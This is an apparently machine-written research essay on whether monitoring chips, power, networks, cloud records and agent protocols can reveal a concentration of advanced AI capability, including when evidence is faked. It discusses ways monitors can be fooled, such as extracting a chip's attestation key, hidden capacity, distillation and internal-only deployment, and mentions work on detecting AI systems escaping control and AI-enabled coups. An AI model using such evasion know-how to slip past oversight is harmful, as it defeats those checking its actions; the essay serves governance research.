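# Can monitoring of computing infrastructure reveal a concentration of advanced AI capability when the evidence may be faked?

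## The question and the computing terms it needs

Compute monitoring means watching the chips, data centres, cloud services and networks that run artificial intelligence (AI) in order to learn what their owners do with them. Researchers have mostly proposed it as a way to check that states and companies follow rules on training large AI models. In principle it could also reveal capability concentration, a state in which one actor, or very few, can use AI capability that others cannot match. Whether it could do so in practice depends on how much observers can learn from the infrastructure, and on how much of that evidence is still useful when an owner tries to hide or fake it.

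A developer might let only its own staff use its best model. They would use it to write code, plan experiments and help train its successor, while customers would get an older model about as good as what competitors sell. Outsiders could count the company's data centres and estimate its chips and electricity supply, and those working for a network carrier could also see how much data goes in and out. What could they infer about the model they cannot use?

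Parts of this case are already real. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described a debate about keeping future frontier models (the most advanced of their time) for internal use only. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), from the Brazilian business outlet Exame, notes that neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation, and that OpenAI had released two new models a week earlier. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, still expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a model for the public slows research down and the leading company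 may earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody outside the companies has the measurements to check it.

Outsiders could estimate roughly how much computation the company can do from its chips and power. Traffic might suggest how much of that computation serves customers. Outsiders could not learn from either how good the internal model is, or that it exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast selling a model with internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. When a company sells a model, outsiders get user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal deployment gives them none of these. Kwon and Casper also write that internal deployment generates no external signals. Taken literally,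 that is too strong, since a model in heavy internal use still occupies chips and uses electricity. Whether this chip and electricity use provides usable evidence is in dispute.

So far the public has learned about such models from people who talked and companies that chose to publish, not from monitoring of power use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, and conceded that the figures would help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on those figures, points to a further gap between OpenAI's latest public model and its next internal one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely before release.

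### Chips, operations and the two kinds of work

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, chip-hours, or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Because accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

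Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. A training run uses a finite total amount of computation and then ends, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP of training compute as the standard level at which a model attracts additional scrutiny. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that rate in real training, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips for nearly ten months or 100,000 chips for one month. These two schedules would look very different to somebody watching the buildings.

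Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computation during inference can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training compute suggests. In the opening case, an outsider who knew the exact size of the training run would therefore still want to know how many chips the staff's copies of the model occupy.

### Six layers of signals and their readers

A protocol-level signal is a trace left by the standard interfaces that chips, networks, clouds and agents use. An observer can read it without inspecting the model. Six layers emit such signals, and each layer's signals normally have their own readers.

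| Layer | What it can show | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which the hardware reports about itself (telemetry) | Whoever runs the machine |
| Facility power | The site's electricity use and waste heat | The operator and its electricity supplier; outsiders can image the heat |
| Network links | Volume and timing of data between chips, and between the site and the world | The operator for internal links, carriers for external ones |
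| Cloud job and billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | The cloud provider, and each customer for its own jobs |
| Model interfaces (APIs) | Number, size and timing of requests to a model | The company serving the model, and each customer for its own requests |
| Agent protocols | Messages through which an AI agent calls tools or other agents | The operators of the software at either end |

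The right-hand column is the awkward one. Most of the readers are the watched party itself or a firm that does business with it.

Cloud records are the best exception, because a company other than the developer often holds them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats them as the most practical layer because providers already collect the core indicators for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection, so a regulator would mainly need access. The paper also cites a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, as a precedent for checking customers' identities. But a developer that owns its data centres doesn't bill itself for using them, so outsiders have no cloud records to examine there.

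Power use is harder to hide, and infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

Chip counters and the links between chips carry far more detail, but outsiders can't see them unless the operator agrees or somebody installs new equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what that equipment would be: security features inside the chip that log its activity, taps on the network between chips, and physical sensors such as power meters. Many of these have yet to be built or stress-tested. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also discuss whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, and they judge that such personnel-based methods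 could be ready soonest.

Agent protocols are the newest and least studied layer. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools and other software. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how public information might reveal AI systems escaping control, observes that an agent working through an API needs only a consumer laptop and an internet connection. The heavy computation happens at the provider, so finding the agent does little to locate the compute. In the opening case, every message would probably be sent and received inside the developer's own network.

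### The argument in five premises

For infrastructure to give warning of a concentration, five things have to hold:

1. A concentration of capability leaves traces in chips, power, networks, clouds or protocols.
2. Somebody outside the organisation can read those traces.
3. The readings are trustworthy.
4. The readings distinguish concentration from ordinary growth.
5. They come early enough for others to act.

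Warning requires all five conditions to hold in the same case. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The condition most likely to fail also depends on the actor. A domestic company may be easy to trust but closed to inspection, while a hostile state may deliberately supply false readings.

The main reason to expect advanced AI to leave traces in computing infrastructure is that it has needed a great deal of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains why regulators use compute as a proxy for capability: training performance improves predictably with it, it can be counted and detected, suppliers can deny it to a buyer, and few firms make the chips. The same paper describes how distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can weaken this link by putting much of the large model's performance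 on local hardware that no central observer sees. Efficiency gains can weaken it too. A staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. If so, a lead could grow at a site without its electricity use rising.

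Kwon and Casper point out that oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Their example is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but regulators would already have to know which company to ask. One alternative to reading traces from outside is to get information from inside the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with some. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose, among other things, what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models. An observer would learn more about the opening case from either measure than from a satellite. Both measures depend on the developer's honesty or on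 a law that binds it, and they cannot be applied to a developer nobody has identified.

Falsified evidence, meaning signals that someone has suppressed, altered, replayed or invented, can defeat a monitor that works well on genuine data. One proposed defence is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its own state or activity. Attestation is reliable only if the private key used to sign it stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Baker and colleagues expect their chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

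Even genuine and complete readings need interpreting. A company that doubles its chips may be pulling away from everyone else, or it may have twice as many customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests comparing the compute a company uses for internal inference with the compute it uses to serve outside users. If the internal share rises from 10% to 40% while customer demand stays level, customer growth cannot explain the change, and the likelier explanation is that AI systems are doing more of the company's research. Companies probably track these figures closely to control costs, but public estimates based on spending miss this detail. The comparison alone also doesn't show concentration. If every leading developer showed the same shift at once, research would be more automated at all of them, but none would necessarily have moved ahead.

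Timing may be the strictest condition. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the point after which intervention no longer works, and it shrinks as a technology accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the reasoning. If two actors follow the same growth curve six months apart, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's capability when capability doubles every year, and four times when it doubles every three months. A monitor that reports twice a year might be adequate at the slower rate but useless at the faster one.

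### A literature built for another job

Most work on monitoring compute began as a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs, rather than to detect concentrated capability. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) bases its list of monitoring measures on limits on training compute and criteria for which data centres to watch. Scher and Thiergart aim to locate AI compute, verify that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirm that model evaluations are authentic. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. They discuss concentration of power as a danger that verification itself might create, since whoever checks everyone's chips collects a great deal of information about everyone.

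Some of this applies directly, since chips can be counted for either purpose and a sensor that tells training from inference would be useful for both. But a treaty inspector has a declared figure to test and a rule that defines a violation, whereas a company that quietly gets far ahead may have declared nothing and broken no rule. Its lead is relative to others, so an observer needs readings from several actors at once. Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries, but a developer that prefers to keep its lead quiet has no reason to offer either.

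The newer task may be easier in one respect, because a commercial developer usually has fewer means of deception than a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart plan for such states hiding their violations, and they conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. For a commercial developer, a rough estimate of its compute could be enough to justify asking questions.

Nobody appears to have tested how far these advantages go. Two searches of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that tests a monitor specifically for capability concentration, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest match, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), states that the field lacks real-time indicators for early warning of rapid capability gains. The research group Epoch AI publicly tracks compute, power and training costs, and the paper proposes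 adding measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. Most of these measures would have to come from the developers' own reports. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of internal deployment, acknowledged a significant lack of information about how companies structure it.

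## What counts as a concentration of AI capability

AI capability is concentrated when one actor, or very few, can use AI that others cannot match. This depends on access, so a partner with permission to run a model counts, but an engineer who helped build it and can't use it doesn't. Concentration is also relative, so capability has not become concentrated if every leading developer's models improve at the same pace.

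Capability also has to be specified task by task. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared the strengths and weaknesses of each developer's highest-rated model at successive dates. Any two developers' profiles were about as similar as chance would predict. Most of the differences were noisy, but a few developers kept an advantage in a particular category over time. A company could therefore look ordinary on average and still be the only leader in a task such as finding software flaws. A leaderboard would also miss any model that only its developer's staff can use.

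### Chips, customers and political power

Hardware ownership, market share and political influence are not themselves concentrations of AI capability, though each can lead to one or follow from one. A company can own a large share of the world's accelerators and rent all of them to other people. It can have most of the customers because its model is cheap, and it can have great political influence even if its AI is mediocre.

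In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They say an extreme concentration of power has three components: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

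Capability concentration, which the paper calls asymmetric software access, is only one of the routes in the first component. The paper lists uneven access to hardware separately and reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. An actor can also combine AI with another advantage, as when a government adds it to an existing security apparatus. That government might become much more powerful using models that anyone can buy, and a monitor for capability concentration would have nothing to detect.

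A warning is most useful at the acquisition stage, because once a majority has lost power, the loss is obvious without monitoring. How much outsiders can observe at that stage depends on how fast the gap in capability opens. According to Stead and Hobbs, it can open gradually as a small lead reinforces itself, rapidly if AI systems begin to improve themselves in one laboratory, or instantly if somebody hacks a system or seizes control of it. A gradual lead may involve years of construction that outsiders can watch, but somebody can take over a system without moving any chips.

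### Exclusive access between companies and inside them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that a small group could seize a state if it alone had AI that surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence. If everyone had such AI, different actors could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects fewer projects, and fewer people within each, to have access.

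AI capability could become concentrated in a few projects, partly because few organisations could afford the largest training runs. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might also gain a lead over the others, and governments might merge projects for security. A project with a large enough lead could then protect it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

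Capability can also be concentrated among a few people within a project. Forethought starts from the situation in 2025, when many employees could use versions of the best models with few safeguards, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably limit which employees can use them, though a chief executive could demand an exemption. Even fewer people would have access if AI systems did the research, because the company would no longer need the researchers who now use powerful models for their work. The remaining leaders might also be able to conceal how good their models are.

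The prediction that the number of leading projects will shrink is the weaker of the two claims. Forethought's evidence of existing concentration was that only three companies had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a demanding science test. That shows that few companies lead, but not that the number is falling, since the same three could keep overtaking one another for years.

Whether a lead lasts may depend on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes tasks on which performance has a useful ceiling from tasks on which more performance is always worth having. On tasks with a ceiling, which probably include drafting a routine contract, smaller developers may eventually reach it as hardware and algorithms improve, so the leader has only a head start. On tasks without one, which may include outplanning a military rival, firms or states that can keep increasing their spending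 on compute exponentially can stay ahead indefinitely.

### What a market index registers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each participant's share and adds the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero when a market has many small participants and equals 1 when a single participant holds the whole market. For five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, it is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.225. The reciprocal, about 4.4, is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index.

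US regulators multiply the index by 10,000. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, their current guidelines treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, while the 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The five-firm market, at 2,250 points, is highly concentrated under the current guidelines but would not have been under the 2010 ones.

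If the second firm secretly obtains a much stronger model and gives it only to its own staff, its market share is still 25%, so the index doesn't change. The table continues the example, assuming that the firm's rivals gain or lose customers in proportion to their size.

| What the second firm does | Its market share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its ordinary models | 25% | 0.225 |
| Secretly obtains a much stronger model for its staff | 25% | 0.225 |
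| Moves chips from customers to the secret model and loses some business | 20% | 0.225 |
| Puts the stronger model on sale and wins customers | 55% | 0.361 |

The index rises only when the firm starts selling the model, which is when outsiders can first use it. For this purpose, the index moves in the wrong direction, because it rises as the firm's exclusive access ends.

Something close to this happened in early 2026, when the market for language-model services had become less concentrated but one developer held a capability it wasn't selling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for these services fell from 4,558 points in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, as OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the later figure "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2010 threshold but not the current one. By the end of that quarter,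 according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company was already using its unreleased model Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and the model was substantially better at cyber tasks than the company's next-best one. The capability claim is Anthropic's own, though the company also reported specific flaws that software maintainers have since fixed.

An observer could apply the same index to chip ownership, but hidden capacity, meaning accelerators or data centres unknown to the monitoring body, would distort it. Suppose five owners' shares of 100,000 known chips give a published index of 0.225. If a sixth owner secretly has another 100,000 chips, the true index is 0.306, so the published figure is too low. If the sixth owner has only 20,000, the true index is 0.184 and the published figure is too high. *Artificial Intelligence* counts unnamed participants in the market total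 but leaves their squared shares out of the index, which keeps its estimates conservative only if the total is right.

### Counting deals, and a broader index

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) calculated the index for links between AI companies. They collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dated November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract relationships such as investments, partnerships and supply deals. A company's share is its fraction of all these relationships. Repeated reports of the same relationship within a month count once.

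The index was 0.054 for compute and hardware, across 740 companies, and 0.036 for models, across 1,204. Both values are about 40 times what equal shares among the same number of companies would give, though they are well below the 0.225 in the five-firm example.

Cen and colleagues warn that their method probably understates concentration because it counts links without weighting them by size. They write that weighting companies by revenue-based market share would likely produce higher figures. Nvidia's 83% share of the chip market, for example, would alone contribute 0.83², or 0.69, to an index weighted by value. That is more than twelve times their hardware figure of 0.054, though the comparison is loose because their hardware category covers far more than chip sales.

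They also say that public documents omit private deals. A more basic difficulty in detecting a secret lead is that a company can use its own model internally without making a deal with anyone, so even a complete record of the industry's contracts would not show that use.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and the share of links held by the top tenth of companies did trend upwards after 2023. But they also cite a rise in the index's reciprocal as evidence, although by their own definition a higher reciprocal means that links are spread more evenly.

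A proposed AI Power Disparity Index would go beyond markets to track power between pairs of groups drawn from academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, it would record the resources one side holds, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what either side would have to give up to exert or resist that influence. The proposal, published in September 2025, is a conceptual framework. It leaves the choice of indicators, data and update schedule to later rounds of expert consultation, and no working version appears to exist. Even a finished index would miss one AI company overtaking its rivals unless it split the technology sector into separate companies, an option the designers mention.

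### A restricted release

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make its Mythos Preview model generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model for defensive security work, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to fix flaws in important software before other developers' models could find them. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved existing members into a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

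This was a concentration of capability by the definition above, because most of the world could not match what the partners could do. The defensive purpose doesn't change that. The concentration was fairly mild, since about 200 organisations could eventually use the model and a few of them compete with Anthropic. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them alone. But Anthropic chose the partners and was the only company controlling access, so a monitor would have to record both how many organisations could use the model and how many controlled access to it to describe the arrangement accurately.

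In June, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public and another, Mythos 5, to a smaller group. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has certain safeguards lifted. Two customers could therefore send requests to identical weights on identical chips and have access to different capabilities. Chip counts and power readings cannot detect this difference because it comes from the customers' permissions.

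### A lead of four months

The capability gap created by a four-month lead depends on the pace of progress. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival has about 1.26 times the rival's capability if capability doubles every year, and about 2.5 times if it doubles every three months.

The importance of a lead also depends on what its holder can do before others catch up. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A hostile owner of such a model could have done a great deal of damage in four months. The same lead would matter much less in drug development, where trials take years. A sensible test is whether the lead lasts long enough for its holder to do something that others could not undo.

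A leader can also keep its advantage by repeatedly developing better models. If rivals match each model in four months but the leader has a better one by then, the same company stays ahead even though no single capability remains exclusive for long. An observer who timed each model separately would record a series of short leads and miss the lasting one.

In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, which is eight to fourteen months after the April announcement. Anthropic is an interested party and its forecast is about many companies, so the first rival could have such a model much sooner.

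### A state that can give orders

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer rather than sorting users by nationality (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The National Law Review calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

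The episode shows that a state can take a capability away from nearly everyone at very short notice, but not that it could have used the models for its own purposes. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* recalls that earlier in the year Anthropic had reportedly refused to let its technology serve domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government later put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. A state concentrates capability in its own hands by commanding a model, not by merely blocking it.

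If a state had the second power over several firms, it would make sense to count them as one actor. If the government in the five-firm example could direct the three largest firms, their combined share would be 75%, and the index would rise from 0.225 to 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595. This could happen without any physical change. Whether the firms count as one actor depends on emergency powers, contracts and how far their managers would resist, so an observer would learn more from legal analysis than from satellite images.

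### A few executives inside one company

The last case, from Forethought, is concentration within a project. For example, a company might let only its chief executive and two colleagues use its best model, while several thousand employees work with an older one. The company's chips, customers and electricity use could be the same as when everyone had access. An index of concentration across companies would not detect the change, so a monitor has to count the people with access as well as the companies.

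If two other companies have equally good models, the three executives have no lead over the outside world, because others can match whatever they do. But if each of those companies also restricts its model to a handful of people, perhaps ten people in the industry can use the best AI. That meets the second part of the definition, "very few", even though no one company is ahead. Forethought also regards coups as a serious risk even when several companies are equally capable.

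Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are the most obvious ways to learn about such an arrangement, but they work only if some staff know about it. The automation that Forethought describes would remove many of the people an investigator would want to interview.

### What a monitor would have to estimate

These cases give a monitor three quantities to estimate: how large the lead is, how long it will last, and how many people control access to it. A moderate lead that three people hold for two years may be more worrying than a large one that 200 organisations share for a few months. Antitrust regulators have their 1,800-point threshold, but none of these three quantities has a comparable accepted threshold, and a monitor who chose one after seeing the data could justify almost any conclusion.

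The size of the lead is the gap, on a given task, between the best capability the leading actor can use and the best anyone else can use. Outsiders cannot test a secret model, so they would have to infer its quality from what went into it, mainly compute. Monitoring infrastructure is therefore most useful for estimating the size of the lead, although the evidence is indirect.

Estimating how long a lead lasts requires a starting date and a forecast of when others will catch up. The date a new data centre comes into use might help establish the starting date. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* offers a possible method for the forecast, since it estimates from past gaps how quickly each developer tends to catch up. But its estimates come from models on leaderboards, where rivals can see the gaps, and a rival may take longer to close a gap it doesn't know about.

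The number of people who control access depends on account permissions, company rules and, in some countries, what the government can order. A building with 100,000 chips looks the same from outside whether 5,000 employees can use the model running there or only three can.

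## How far computing power stands in for capability

An estimate of a company's compute is a useful proxy for the capability of its secret models only if the company uses that compute for frontier AI and more compute reliably yields better models.

### The case for the proxy

Compute is physical, countable and scarce. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for special memory and lithography machines. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. Anyone who wants ten times as many chips has to buy them from a few sellers and find a building for them. Model weights are much easier to move, since those of the top open models take up about a terabyte.

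More compute has also tended to produce stronger models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the MMLU-Pro benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to explain each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

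Compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm or country is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

That frontier result rests largely on two models, Llama 2 70B at the start and GPT-4.5 at the end. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for release period, those at the 10th percentile would have needed 41 times more compute to match those at the 90th. Based on the regression's slope, that gap is equivalent to scoring 50% rather than 78% with equal compute. The study had no access to secret models, so applying its results to them assumes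 that they follow the same pattern.

### Owning, renting and using chips

The most detailed public estimates of developers' compute are in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls them more tentative than the group's standard data. They start from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Under assumptions about the mix of chips, this is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide. The percentage is uncertain partly because nobody knows how quickly buyers install their chips. Sellers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

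| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million, mostly rented | Leaves out copies of its models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, which might add 25% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, mostly rented | Relies partly on a memo by its competitor OpenAI |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Size of its smaller sites |
| Google | About 4 million owned and running | How much its AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses |
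| Meta | About 2.3 million owned, not all of it running | How much goes to frontier AI and how much to recommending posts and advertisements |

Companies rank differently depending on whether the measure is the chips they own, the chips they rent or the chips they use for frontier AI. A register of owners would list most of OpenAI's compute under cloud companies such as Microsoft. It would put Google far ahead, with about a quarter of the world's total, although Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Even that split doesn't show how much Google uses for frontier AI, because the cloud half includes compute that serves Google's own Gemini models to businesses, and the other half includes compute that runs recommendation systems.

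Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total computing power. At 40%, DeepMind would have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI, and at 45% it would have had 1.8 million, slightly more. So even a perfect count of Google's chips would not show whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute for frontier AI.

How Meta splits its compute is just as unclear. By outside estimates, about half of its compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025, but the company later shifted its priorities towards frontier AI and signed large rental deals of its own. Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

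Chips can also change users without changing location or owner. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Based on the end-2025 figures, the deal would cut the compute available to xAI by almost half and raise Anthropic's by up to 30%.

"Frontier use" covers several activities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The rest went to final training runs and serving customers. Companies rarely publish this breakdown, and two companies with the same total compute could divide it very differently.

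The leading developers' shares of the world's computing power are probably rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of that stock, and their combined compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

### A better model from less training

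Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, although OpenAI has not published the figures. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

This happened because developers changed how they train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines it, for example by rewarding correct reasoning. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques that gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training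 and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model than GPT-4.5, probably because applying them to a model of that size would have taken too long while competitors were catching up.

Ranking the two models by the size of their final training runs would therefore have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total research compute would have been a better guide. Projected spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-4.5 is the last model in the frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues, so their 80–90% figure describes the years before this change had its full effect.

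Compute can be an even less reliable guide to capability when comparing models from different companies. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released a month later, scores 150 with less than a seventh of that compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with about 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the scores are uncertain enough that the three models may be equally capable. But even if the compute figures are off by a large margin, Grok 4 still used far more compute than Kimi K2.5 and scores no higher.

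### How fast efficiency improves

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. The low figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several other estimates of about 3-fold or 4-fold, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

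The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

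The results for individual levels run from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as evidence that the method is unreliable. The critic also objected to the inclusion of two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When the analyst removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, because developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a reduction of about 13-fold, well above the older estimate.

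Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these studies, calls the evidence shoddy, and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a model that takes roughly 10^26 FLOP to train, or about ten months on 10,000 H100 chips.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Stated range | Chips for the same ten-month run two years later |
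|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1,100 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 100 |
| MIRI, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 25 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | none given | 3 |

At the faster rates, a monitor that watched only large clusters would soon miss models that had once required one. But the smallest numbers are for reproducing an existing capability, often by training on a larger model's output, and they leave out the compute used to produce the larger model. Even if three chips could reproduce an old capability, it would not follow that they could have produced it first.

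Fast yearly efficiency gains also do not by themselves give any developer a lead. If every developer becomes ten times as efficient, their relative positions stay the same. Only the gains that one developer keeps to itself create a gap. Most of these estimates do not isolate those gains, but the comparison by Mertens and colleagues does. They found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others, while proprietary methods contributed only modestly to the best models.

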